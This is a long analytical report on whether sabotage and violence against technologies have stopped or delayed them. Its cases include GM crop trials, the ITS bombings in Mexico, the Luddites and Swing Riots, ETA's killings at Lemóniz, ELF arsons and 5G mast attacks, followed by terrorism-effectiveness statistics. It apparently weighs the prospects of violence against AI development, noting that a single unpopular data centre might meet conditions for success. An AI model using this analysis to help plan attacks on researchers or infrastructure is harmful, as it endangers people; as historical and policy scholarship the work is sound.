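GM research in Europe shrank, and applications for field trials in the European Union fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. But regulation was changing over the same years. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and in 2001 it adopted stricter rules for releasing them. Supermarkets were also removing GM ingredients because customers did not want them. Companies had little reason to run trials of crops they could neither grow nor sell, whether or not activists were likely to destroy the trials.

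Restrictive policy kept GM crops out of Austria without much sabotage. The country had banned a GM maize by 1997, and more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering that year, but Austria is not among the countries where Kuntz found most of the attacks. In Spain, under the same European rules, farmers went on planting GM maize on a large scale. American saboteurs also destroyed GM research, including through arson by the Earth Liberation Front, but this did not keep GM crops out. American regulators approved them, and GM varieties now cover more than nine-tenths of the country's maize and soya fields.

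Between 1999 and 2003 the British government ran large trials to see how GM crops affected wildlife, and activists damaged some of them. Enough survived for the scientists to finish, and they found that two of the three crops covered by the main results were worse for wildlife than conventional ones. This was the best evidence for the activists' own side, and it would have been lost if they had succeeded in destroying the trials. The government then refused to let farmers grow those two crops. It approved the third, a maize, with conditions, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because the conditions made it unprofitable.

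Some opponents would reply that the destruction put GM crops on the front pages and so helped to bring about the regulation. This is plausible, especially in France, where the farmers' leader José Bové became famous partly by destroying crops and went to prison for it. But in the same years, the scandal over BSE, or "mad cow disease", badly damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, and environmental and consumer groups campaigned lawfully against GM crops. Nobody has a good way to separate the effect of the destruction from the effects of the scandal and the lawful campaigns.

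The losses in Europe did not halt the technology. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of public acceptance in much of Europe. Farmers worldwide planted under 2 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019. Regulators and shoppers were mainly responsible for the long delay in planting in Europe, while the rest of the world largely went ahead.

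### Nanotechnology and robotics in Mexico

Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS), the best-known eco-extremist group, began its campaign in Mexico in April 2011. Its main target was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which the Mexican government had been promoting as a strategic field since 2002. *Armed resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a report for the journal *Nature*, describes two bombs sent that spring to the same engineering head at a university near Mexico City. The first wounded a security guard, and security staff found the second in time.

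On 8 August a parcel arrived at the Monterrey Institute of Technology for Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who directed its technology-transfer centre. He took it to Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, and it exploded when Aceves opened it. Aceves suffered a serious lung injury, and Herrera had burns and a burst eardrum. In December another package slightly burned a teacher in Pachuca. ITS also sent a device to Greenpeace Mexico, which the group considered too moderate.

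The evidence that ITS was responsible for the August bomb is reasonably good. According to eSchool News' *Anti-technology group attacks university researchers* (2011), the State of Mexico's attorney general identified the group from a partly destroyed note at the scene. Prosecutors also said that a description in the group's manifesto matched physical evidence that officials had not made public.

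The campaign frightened people. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, some perhaps from imitators, and universities in seven states and the capital tightened security. At one university in Puebla, two guards escorted visitors to their meetings after a 15-minute identity check. Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist whose laboratory was burned by arsonists in September 2011, told Phillips that she was terrified of these people. Phillips does not attribute that fire to ITS.

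But the researchers went on with their work. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated a nanotechnology department, said that enrolment in the country's nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 students in 2011 to 800 in 2012. He had an interest in saying so, and one year's enrolment partly reflects decisions that students made before the attacks. Still, he gave a concrete reason to expect the field to continue, saying that researchers who switched fields would lose decades of work and millions in investment. The only job change Phillips reports is that of Herrera, who left his post as director of the technology park but stayed in academia as head of postgraduate studies.

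Silvia Ribeiro, who worked for a group that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research, thought the attacks were helping the technology. She complained that the bombs had polarised the debate, so that people felt they had to choose between nanotechnology and the bombers.

Counter-terrorism papers often add a murder to this record. Lubrano says ITS killed a "nanotechnology scientist" in Mexico in 2011. The victim appears to be Ernesto Méndez Salinas, whom attackers shot in his car in Morelos that November. He published on viruses and was not a nanotechnologist. His staff record at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), *Reporte individual* (2025), places him at its Institute of Biotechnology.

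It is also doubtful that ITS killed him. Mexican newspapers reported arrests in January and February 2012, and investigators blamed a criminal gang with no connection to the group. More than a year later, *Mexican Anarchists Are Blowing Up Scientists And The Government Is Freaked* (Business Insider, 2013) reported that ITS had "recently" claimed the killing, which had previously been linked to a series of carjackings. The arrests don't prove who killed him, but ITS's claim is weak evidence against the police findings because it surfaced so late and the group wanted a frightening reputation.

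Investigators and courts have contradicted other claims by ITS. In 2016 it claimed the murder of a member of staff at the national university's chemistry faculty, which investigators traced to a quarrel with colleagues. In 2017 it claimed to have killed Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman who died on the same university's campus, but in 2019 a court convicted her boyfriend. At least one claim was true. In 2022 a Scottish court jailed a Greek man for leaving a bomb in an Edinburgh park four years earlier, an attack that ITS had claimed. The group's statements therefore have some value as evidence, but a database that accepts all of them will make the group look much deadlier than it was. The 48 attacks that Lubrano says it claimed are best read as an upper limit on its own activity.

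ITS may not have been trying to stop nanotechnology by the end, if it ever was. Torres-Soriano (2026), in *On the margins of terrorist propaganda*, studied the group's publications from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that it came to treat violence as an end in itself. It did not want to persuade anyone or win recruits, and it took pride in being hated. In 2014 it explained an attack with "We attacked because we wanted to". Kaczynski, whom the group had admired, wrote a scathing letter in 2012 criticizing its idea of revolution as naive. A group like this can injure people for years without caring whether the research continues, so its failure to stop the research is weaker evidence about what a more purposeful campaign could do.

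### The cost of security

Guards, fences and identity checks slow research even when no attack succeeds, because they take money and time. In Switzerland, for example, scientists grew GM wheat in field trials between 2008 and 2010. In June 2008 masked activists destroyed part of the trial near Zurich. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2011) calculated that for every euro spent on the research itself, the project spent 78 cents on security, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on official supervision.

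Each euro of research therefore cost €2.26 in all. Without security it would have cost €1.48, and the same budget could have paid for about 50% more research. That is a substantial delay for a small group of scientists with a fixed grant. The case also makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of the sabotage threat from that of regulation, since biosafety and supervision together cost 48 cents, while security to keep activists out cost 78 cents.

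In 2012 and 2013, Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute, tested a GM wheat designed to repel aphids, and activists announced that they would destroy it. The research cost about £730,000, while fences and other security cost about £2.2 million, three times as much. The security protected the crop, so the scientists could finish the trial and learn that the wheat did not repel aphids.

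Bernauer and colleagues expected few further trials in Switzerland unless the government set up a protected site that several projects could share. The government did so, and the guarded field near Zurich opened in 2014. Sharing a site makes security much cheaper because experiments behind the same fence can use the same guards. Security costs are therefore hardest on small, scattered projects. For a company spending billions on a data centre, a bill the size of Rothamsted's would be negligible.

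Security checks can also do harm that doesn't show up in a budget. Méndez Rojas told Phillips that some visitors had stopped coming to see him because of the checks, though he also felt safer. Hugo Aboites, an education specialist in Mexico City, worried that universities were creating an atmosphere of "institutionalised fear". Research depends on informal visits, and nobody has measured how losing them affects it.

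### Why individuals and isolated sites gave way

A threatened scientist and her family bear nearly all of the danger, while the benefits of her work go mostly to other people. She can usually end the danger by switching to another research topic, often without losing her salary, so switching is sensible for her even if the research is valuable. A company or a government spreads the danger over many employees, can pay for protection, and may fear that giving in will invite more threats. This difference probably explains why Ringach gave up research on monkeys while his university went to court to protect the colleagues who continued.

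Sites are vulnerable when they have no backup. Cambridge had one proposed building, a rising cost estimate and no work under way. The Colmar scientists had one plot of vines that had taken years to grow. Huntingdon looked almost as exposed in 2001, but other lenders, exchanges and eventually the state could replace the partners it lost. Government support was very important there, and drug companies gave ministers a strong reason to provide it. Huntingdon got an account at the Bank of England, which an obscure project with few allies would have been less likely to get.

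Individual researchers can be easy to drive out, but losing one usually does little to stop a technology, because a field with thousands of researchers barely needs any one of them. The effect is greater where the expertise is rare. Only a few European laboratories do the kind of primate research that Logothetis did, so the loss of his laboratory may have slowed that work in Europe for a time, though he took his knowledge with him to China.

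Violence could have delayed these fields more than the visible record suggests, because newspapers report a scientist who resigns after an attack but not a student who chooses another subject or a researcher who decides not to apply for a grant. However, the overall numbers for animal experiments, GM crops and nanotechnology students kept rising during the attacks, so any such losses were not large enough to stop overall growth.

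| Case | Aim | Harm | Official response | Local stop | Delay to the field | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Mathematics Research Center, Wisconsin, 1970 | End university work for the army | One dead, three injured | Three bombers jailed | No; the centre moved | None visible | No |
| CLODO, France, 1980 and 1983 | Resist computerised surveillance | Tens of millions of francs in damage | Police raid; no member identified | Temporary, at some offices | None visible | No |
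| Kaczynski, United States, 1978–1995 | Bring down industrial society | Three dead, 23 injured | Long FBI investigation; life in prison | No | None visible | No |
| Huntingdon Life Sciences, 1999–2014 | Close the company | Assaults, threats, property damage | New laws, state banking and insurance, long sentences | No | None visible | No |
| Cambridge primate centre, abandoned 2004 | Prevent its construction | Mainly higher costs | Government overruled the planning inspector | Yes, with lawful objections a major cause | Possible but unmeasured | No |
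| Individual primate researchers, 2000s and 2010s | End their experiments | Threats, arson, harassment | Court orders and prosecutions | Yes, in several cases | Possible in a few specialities | No |
| GM crop trials, Europe, 1990s to 2010s | Keep GM crops out of fields | About 80 public experiments attacked by 2012 | Mixed verdicts; guarded sites | Yes, many | Yes in Europe, mainly from regulation and weak demand | No |
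| ITS, Mexico, from 2011 | First nanotechnology, later violence for its own sake | Several injured; claimed killings mostly doubtful or false | Campus security and police investigations | No | None visible | No |

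## Attacks on machines, power plants and networks

One night's damage can end a laboratory experiment, but a technology in everyday use is harder to stop because it is spread over thousands of workshops, farms or phone masts whose owners earn money from it. Even so, English workers kept some machines out of their districts for years. In the Basque Country, the armed separatist group ETA killed five people who worked on a nuclear power station at Lemóniz. The station never opened, and of all large projects it is the one most likely to have been stopped by violence.

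### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters around Nottingham who made stockings on hand-worked frames. Many rented their frames from the hosiers who bought their work. Knitters had used such frames for about two centuries and did not want to get rid of them. They complained about falling pay, untrained labour and hosiers who used wider frames to make cheap, poor-quality goods.

Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes a campaign that began as bargaining. In February 1811, knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, removed small parts from the knitting frames and held them in churches to press for better terms. In March, after magistrates dispersed a meeting in Nottingham, the knitters broke about 60 frames at Arnold. Two weeks later, a public meeting condemned them but also resolved to restore the old rates of pay, and the district was fairly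 quiet until the autumn.

Trade then got worse, and the attacks resumed on a larger scale. In November, a defender at Bulwell shot one of the attackers dead. The others broke the wide frames in the house but left the standard ones alone. By the usual count, Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 of the about 25,000 frames in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire in the first three months of the campaign. According to Murray State University's account, public negotiations in December failed to restore the old wages and frame rents, and frame-breaking continued into the spring of 1812 and returned in 1814.

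In Yorkshire the target was the machine itself, the new shearing frame. It did the work of croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. By early April 1812 the croppers had destroyed most of the frames around Leeds outside the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. They then attacked the large mills, with less success. Defenders at Rawfolds mill killed two attackers on 12 April, and soon afterwards Luddites murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill. In Lancashire and Cheshire, attacks on power looms merged with food riots and radical politics.

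The government sent about 12,000 troops. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) notes that this was more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The main wave of attacks had already subsided by then, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes partly to the repression and partly to a recovery in trade.

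The croppers gained very little time. Yorkshire had about 100 shearing frames in 1806 and more than 1,400 in 1817, when about a third of the croppers had no work. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. The Nottingham knitters, who were not trying to abolish a machine, are harder to judge by such figures. Hobsbawm argues that their bargaining by riot worked at least as well as any other pressure workers could apply before national trade unions existed. The knitters won several pay rises, though employers soon reversed them.

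### Machines kept out for a few years

Hobsbawm defends the machine-breakers in his essay, but he concedes that they could not have prevented the triumph of industrial capitalism. He argues only that they delayed particular machines in particular places, and there is good evidence for this. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 prevented the widespread use of the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, until the late 1780s. Lancashire workers also attacked jennies in 1768 and 1769, but soon accepted them because the cotton trade was growing fast enough to employ the people the machines displaced.

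Wiltshire had a similar delay. In 1802 cloth workers there burned mills and barns to keep out shearing frames and gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth. A few manufacturers adopted the machines under guard, but most waited several years. Petitioners in 1816 said that the town of Trowbridge had had neither machine during the war and complained that the number of machines was now "Increasing Every Day".

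Fear of the workers was only one reason employers delayed adopting machines. New machines were expensive and often unprofitable at first, and small employers disliked them because they strengthened larger rivals. In Rossendale, Lancashire, woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed any. Hobsbawm concludes that nobody can say how much of each delay was due to the workers and how much to reluctant employers.

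He also explains why machine-breakers usually acted too late. Employers tended to install machines in good times, when other work was available and few people objected strongly. By the time hardship returned, a new group of workers was running the machines, and the workers they had replaced could do little more than damage them from outside.

A district that kept machines out still had to compete with districts that used them. According to Hobsbawm, fear of the weavers is supposed to have kept machines out of Norwich. Griffin writes that by 1816, competition from mechanised Yorkshire had put the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia almost completely out of work. Kaczynski raised this problem about restraint in general, and the Norwich weavers could not solve it by acting only in Norwich.

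### The Swing Riots

The farm labourers of 1830 seem to have done better than the Luddites, though they were poorer and less organised. Their main winter work was threshing, which meant separating grain from its husk by hand with a flail. It could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farms no longer needed most of them.

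In August 1830 a group from the Elham valley in Kent began to break threshing machines after warning the farmers to stop using them. The court could have sentenced the first men it convicted to seven years' transportation, but it gave them four days in gaol, and labourers elsewhere took this as approval. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, wage riots and threatening letters signed "Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830 alone. The government sent in troops and set up a special commission, which passed 252 death sentences. The government executed 19 people and transported nearly 500.

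Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had no less unrest than others before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. The estimated size of the effect is less believable. The soil method implies that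 each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, whereas the simple comparison gives about 0.4, and the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap to the many machines that nobody advertised.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019), an earlier working paper from the same research, also covers the spread of machines after the attacks. It uses advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from eight years between 1832 and 1853. To compare similar farming country, it includes only rural parishes within 35 km of a place where rioters had attacked a threshing machine. Allowing for earlier machines, population and region, a parish at an average distance from the nearest attack took up 42% more machinery than one where an attack had happened. Parishes with attacks also had fewer inventors who registered patents in the following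 decade.

If this is right, it is the best measurement anywhere of violence slowing the spread of a technology. But there are several reasons for caution:

- Advertisements are a poor record of machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had published an advertisement that mentioned one. After 1830 a nervous farmer near the riots had a further reason not to advertise, which would exaggerate the gap.
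- Rioters did not choose parishes at random. The places they attacked probably had more unemployed labourers, and a farmer with plenty of cheap labour gains less from a machine. The soil method might have helped with this, but Voth and Caprettini used it only for the causes of the riots.
- The result on patents leaves out parishes close to the main manufacturing centres, where about three-quarters of patents originated.
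- The 2020 journal article leaves out the finding on later adoption.

Other historians support the general picture, if not the number. Hobsbawm considered the wrecking of 1830 "the most effective of all", because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. The agricultural historian E. J. T. Collins found that many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers or because their landlords ordered it, and that employers were still heeding the lesson in the 1860s. Some threshed their wheat by machine but kept the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many people at once.

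Collins also offers a rival explanation, that farmers were slow to mechanise mainly because they had too many workers. Local ratepayers had to support the unemployed, so a machine that saved wages added to the cost of poor relief. Threshing machines spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more labour for other tasks, and faster still after 1850, as people left the countryside. Some farmers were glad to be rid of the machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers whom the crowds had not reached were putting their machines out to be broken.

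Both explanations are probably partly true. The riots made using a threshing machine more dangerous at a time when many farmers gained little from having one. This delayed adoption by perhaps ten or twenty years in some counties, but by the end of the century machines did nearly all of England's threshing.

### Lemóniz

The Spanish utility Iberduero began building two nuclear reactors at Lemóniz, on the coast near Bilbao, in the early 1970s. Spain was still a dictatorship, and local people had little say. After Franco died in 1975, opposition grew quickly. About 50,000 people marched against the plant in August 1976, and at least 150,000 demonstrated in Bilbao in July 1977, in one of the largest anti-nuclear protests Europe had seen.

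ETA joined later that year. It attacked a police post at the site in December 1977, and its bombs killed two workers in March 1978 and a third in June 1979. It also attacked Iberduero's offices and equipment across the region, more than 200 times by some counts. In January 1981 it kidnapped José María Ryan, the plant's chief engineer, gave the company a week to demolish the plant, and killed him when the week was over. There was a general strike in protest, and large crowds, including many people who opposed the plant, marched against ETA.

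Work on the reactors largely stopped. The Basque government tried to restart the project under public management. In May 1982 ETA killed Ángel Pascual, Ryan's successor, and construction never resumed. A new Socialist government in Madrid then included both Lemóniz reactors in a national moratorium, which Parliament approved in 1984 and made permanent ten years later. Electricity customers paid the owners of the cancelled reactors about €4.4 billion in compensation, roughly half of it for Lemóniz.

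ETA claimed a victory. But there were other reasons to abandon the plant, and each might have been enough.

Mass protest came first and involved far more people. Plans for other reactors on the Basque coast and in Navarre never reached construction. At Lemóniz, however, Iberduero kept building through the largest demonstrations, and protest alone had not stopped the project by 1981.

The government also had financial reasons to cancel the reactors. Spanish planners had forecast rapid growth in demand for electricity, but demand fell short of their forecasts after the oil crises of the 1970s. The utilities had borrowed heavily, much of it in foreign currency, to build reactors that the country no longer needed. The government cancelled five reactors under the moratorium, including three outside the Basque Country that ETA had no campaign against: two at Valdecaballeros in Extremadura and one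 at Trillo, east of Madrid.

The timing, however, suggests that the killings mattered. Reactors at Almaraz and Ascó, begun at about the same time as Lemóniz, started supplying electricity in 1981 and 1983. The government let builders finish several others that were well advanced, and the last opened in 1988. The first Lemóniz reactor was nearly finished when Pascual died, and without the attacks it would probably have been running before the moratorium. The second was further behind and might well have ended up like Valdecaballeros.

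So violence was probably necessary to stop the first reactor, but not sufficient. ETA halted the work, and a government with too many reactors then had little reason to restart it. A government that badly needed the electricity could have put the site under military guard and brought in engineers from elsewhere.

Other governments went ahead with nuclear plants after attacks on them. In January 1982 an attacker fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor in France and did slight damage. The reactor began supplying the French grid four years later, and a new government closed it in the late 1990s for political and economic reasons. In December 1982 the armed wing of the African National Congress bombed the Koeberg plant near Cape Town shortly before it was due to open. Nobody died, and the damage delayed the plant by about 18 months. South Africa's government wanted nuclear power and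 had few other sources of electricity in the area, so it completed the plant, which is still running.

ETA's later campaigns against construction were less successful. Around 1990 it attacked contractors on a motorway through the Leizarán valley. The authorities changed part of the route in 1992, and the road opened in 1995. In 2008 ETA killed Ignacio Uria, whose company was working on a high-speed railway in the Basque Country, but construction continued.

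ETA was also much larger than any anti-technology group has been, and a substantial minority of Basques supported it or at least its aims. It killed more than 800 people in all and was at its deadliest around 1980, so engineers at Lemóniz had good reason to believe its threats. Its campaign stopped work there but did not end nuclear power in Spain, which had ten working reactors by the end of the 1980s and still got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2024.

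### Wyhl

Opponents stopped a nuclear plant at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, without killing anybody. The village is in wine-growing country on the upper Rhine, and farmers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would harm their vines. But in January 1975, 55% of the villagers who voted favoured selling the land to the utility.

Building began at Wyhl in February, and several hundred people occupied the site the next day. Police removed them after two days. That weekend about 28,000 people gathered there, and many of them broke through the fence and retook the site. They stayed for about nine months. Occupying the site was illegal, so the campaign was not entirely lawful, but the occupiers attacked nobody. They spent much of their time running a sort of open-air college with lectures on nuclear power.

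Meanwhile, local councils and residents sued to stop the plant. A court in Freiburg suspended construction in March 1975, but a higher court lifted the suspension. In 1977 the Freiburg court cancelled the building permit because it wanted stronger protection around the reactor, and in 1982 the higher court overruled it again. The state government now had the legal right to build, but it would have faced another occupation. In 1983 its premier, Lothar Späth, said the region would not need the plant for at least ten years. The plant was never built, and the site is now a nature reserve.

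At both Wyhl and Lemóniz, opposition delayed a project for years, while forecasts of demand fell until the government no longer wanted the plant. The two cases differed in the harm done to other people and in what happened to the movement. Wyhl became a model for campaigners across West Germany, whereas the murder of Ryan split the opponents of Lemóniz and brought crowds onto the streets against ETA. But the success at Wyhl was only local, and the same state later opened new reactors at Philippsburg and Neckarwestheim.

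### A ski resort, phone masts and a car factory

Attackers have had much less effect on things that companies were building in many places at once. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a loose network of environmentalist saboteurs, most active in the United States from the mid-1990s. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 239 significant arsons or bombings by environmental and animal-rights extremists between 1995 and 2010, many of them by the ELF. The attackers killed nobody and did many millions of dollars of damage, mostly to buildings, vehicles and logging equipment, but also to some crop research.

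The most expensive fires rarely changed what their targets did. In October 1998 the ELF burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to stop an expansion into forest where lynx might live. The fires caused about $12 million in damage, but Vail rebuilt and opened the new slopes in January 2000. In 2003 a fire destroyed a large apartment block under construction in San Diego, at a cost of around $50 million, and the developer later completed the project. Insurance paid for much of this kind of damage.

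One fire did permanently close a business, a horse slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, that arsonists burned down in 1997. Its owners continued to slaughter horses at a plant in Illinois until that state banned the practice in 2007. New laws and court rulings closed the last horse slaughterhouses in the country that year.

Attacks on mobile phone masts spread through Britain in the spring of 2020, as a false theory circulated that 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, caused or spread Covid-19. Arsonists had damaged about 80 masts by early May, and members of the public threatened or abused many telephone engineers. Some of the masts did not carry 5G. One of them served a temporary hospital in Birmingham, where patients could have no visitors and relied on their phones to speak to their families.

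The network still grew about tenfold that year, from roughly 300 sites to 3,000, according to the regulator Ofcom. By 2024 Ofcom estimated that a 5G signal from at least one company was available outside more than 90% of British homes and businesses. The government caused the rollout's one serious delay. In July 2020 ministers ordered the phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei, and they expected this and their earlier restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

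The March 2024 attack on Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, was more effective, though only briefly. In one night, and at little expense, a few people from a left-wing extremist group calling itself the Volcano Group sabotaged the factory's electricity supply. Production stopped for about a week, and thousands of nearby homes temporarily lost power. Tesla put its losses in the hundreds of millions of euros, though it had a reason to give a high figure.

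The sabotage came when Tesla was politically vulnerable. Two weeks earlier, 62% of local voters had rejected its plan to expand the site in a non-binding ballot, and protesters were camping in the forest it wanted to clear. The vote led Tesla to reduce the area of forest it planned to fell, and the council approved the revised plan in May. It is hard to find a concession that resulted from the sabotage. Weak demand has since been a bigger problem for the factory than the sabotage was. Tesla's sales in Europe fell by more than a quarter in 2025, which left it with little need to expand.

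### Attacks on American infrastructure since 1970

The researcher Humpal has compiled a longer list of 194 attacks on infrastructure in the United States from 1970 to mid-2025, or about three or four a year. Over roughly the same period, the country's electricity generation nearly tripled.

The count doesn't measure how much harm each attack did, and a few attacks can matter more than all the others. An attack on the power supply of Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without electricity in cold weather, but the utility restored it in four days. Storms damage networks every year, so their operators have repair crews, spare equipment and alternative routes, which also help after sabotage.

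The low rate of attacks may not last, because most of those 55 years came before large numbers of people were worried about AI. The attacks since 2025 whose perpetrators name AI as a reason may be the start of an increase. Still, even a tenfold rise, from four attacks a year to forty, would probably leave most construction untouched.

### What the successes had in common

The Swing rioters, the Wiltshire cloth workers and the opponents of Lemóniz lived in very different societies, but they had some of the same advantages.

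These campaigns were each fought over particular places. Iberduero could not move a half-built reactor to another province when its engineers were afraid to come to work, and a farmer could not take his corn to be threshed in a county where nobody was breaking machines. By contrast, a phone company that loses one mast can serve most of the same customers from others, and a developer with projects in several states can put its money into a different project.

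The owners could also manage without what was attacked. Farmers had plenty of men to thresh with flails, and Spain had more reactors than it could use. This mattered at least as much as the violence, because owners weigh the danger against what they expect to gain. By contrast, South Africa wanted the Koeberg nuclear plant enough to repair it, and Vail wanted its new ski slopes enough to rebuild after a fire.

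Wide public support also helped attackers. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though many small employers must have known who had broken their frames. The people who burned phone masts in 2020 had no such protection, because most people wanted their phones to work, especially during a lockdown. At Lemóniz, many people wanted the plant stopped but far fewer supported murder, and ETA benefited from a cause that others had made popular.

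This makes it difficult to credit the violence with more than a share of the results. The opponents at Wyhl faced a single site and weak demand, had strong local support, and won without killing anyone. Where those conditions were missing, as with 5G, large numbers of attacks achieved almost nothing. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that conditions mattered more than tactics. A single unpopular data centre with doubtful finances might meet all these conditions. Frontier AI as a whole meets hardly any, because several rich companies are building it in several countries for customers who want it. The possible exception is public support, since many people would like AI development to slow down.

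## Statistics and experiments on whether political violence works

Violence has a poor record in most statistical comparisons of political campaigns, and groups that mainly attack civilians have one of the worst. Researchers now disagree about how much better nonviolence does.

### How often terrorist groups reach their goals

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) compared the stated goals of 28 groups with what they achieved, covering every group the US State Department had listed as a foreign terrorist organisation since 2001. Together they had 42 policy objectives and achieved three, or 7%. Hezbollah drove multinational peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon, which he counted as two successes, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. Including what he called "limited successes" raised the rate to 17%. Economic sanctions, which scholars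 generally consider a weak tool, had worked 34% of the time in the leading study he cites.

Abrahms counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, even when something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. Both choices make terrorism look more effective. But every group in his sample was still active in 2001, so the sample leaves out any that had already won and disbanded, which probably makes terrorism look less effective than it was. It also leaves out the many groups that collapse within a year, which has the opposite effect. One of the three successes, by the Tamil Tigers, ended when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the group in 2009.

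His measure also excludes victories that were not a group's main aim. He counts the Basque group ETA as a failure because it never won sovereignty, even though it evidently helped to stop the Lemóniz power station.

Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three of eight cases, while groups that wanted to transform or destroy a country's political system failed in all 22. Abrahms thought the choice of target mattered even more than the goal. The groups behind all three successes mostly attacked soldiers, police or diplomats. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved a policy goal, even a modest one.

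Abrahms explains this with correspondent inference theory, an idea from social psychology that people infer someone's goals from the effects of his actions. If a boy's mother closes a door and the room gets quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. In the same way, people whose neighbours have died in a bombing conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society, whatever the bombers say they want, and see no point in making concessions. If this is right, someone who attacked AI researchers to win a safety law would have trouble convincing people that the law would satisfy him.

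A simpler explanation is that a group able to fight an army is stronger than one that can only bomb a market. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, reports that when Abrahms later controlled for the strength of both sides and the scale of the group's goals, attacks on civilians were still associated with fewer concessions. But strength is hard to measure, so it may still explain some of the difference.

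Seth Jones and Martin Libicki studied a much longer list of groups in RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008). Of 648 groups active at some time between 1968 and 2006, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active. Of those that had ended, 43% had reached a political settlement, 40% had been broken up by police and intelligence services, 7% had been defeated by military force and 10% had won.

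Ten per cent of 268 is about 27 groups, or 4% of the full list, so the figure doesn't mean that one terrorist group in ten wins. But some of the groups that settled must have got part of what they wanted, and Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were more likely to settle. Counting only outright victories therefore understates how useful violence was to some of the people who used it.

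Their findings on group size are probably the most relevant to AI. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, but groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. No known group of violent anti-technology extremists has come close to 1,000 members. Size itself may not explain all of the larger groups' advantage, because a popular cause or a weak government would help a group both grow and win.

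Neither study has a comparison group. A success rate of 7% is low, but the same groups might have failed by any method. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Virginia Page Fortna compared about 100 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, separating those that systematically used indiscriminate violence against civilians from those that did not. She counted outright victory, or a settlement that gave the rebels concessions, as success. The groups that used terrorism did worse, but their wars lasted longer, so terrorism may have helped them survive.

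The main difficulty with Fortna's study is that rebels may turn to terrorism because they are already losing. She controlled for military strength, but no dataset records whether commanders privately believed the war was going badly. Her result on survival fits the Mexican group ITS rather well, since it went on claiming attacks for years without stopping any research.

### Studies in which violence won concessions

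Some researchers have found that violence works. Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied suicide attacks from 1980 to 2003, linked six of 11 campaigns to significant policy changes by the target government. Abrahms objects that ten of the 11 campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape counted small gains as victories. Two of Pape's successes were Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994, although the number of Israeli settlers rose sharply in the same period. They mostly disagree about how much a group must gain to count as successful.

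Jakana Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, set a lower bar for success than outright victory. She followed African civil wars month by month from 1989 to 2010 and found that governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels, and to make concessions, after the rebels carried out more terrorist attacks. Fortna and Thomas could both be right, because a government may agree to talks to stop the bombing and still refuse to give the rebels what they are fighting for.

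Eric Gould and Esteban Klor studied public opinion in Israel in *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010). People in areas that had suffered attacks became more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, but after a certain point further attacks hardened their views. This is some evidence against correspondent inference theory, since at least some people responded to attacks on civilians by wanting to concede more.

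William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) covers conflicts closer to a dispute about technology, because most of the groups wanted something less than a new government. Gamson studied 53 American protest groups that began between 1800 and 1945, asking whether their opponents came to accept them and whether they won new advantages for the people they represented. Only eight groups had used violence, but they won new advantages more often than average. Gamson thought violence was partly a symptom of success, since groups tend to fight when they are confident of winning. He also found that groups trying to remove their opponents nearly always failed.

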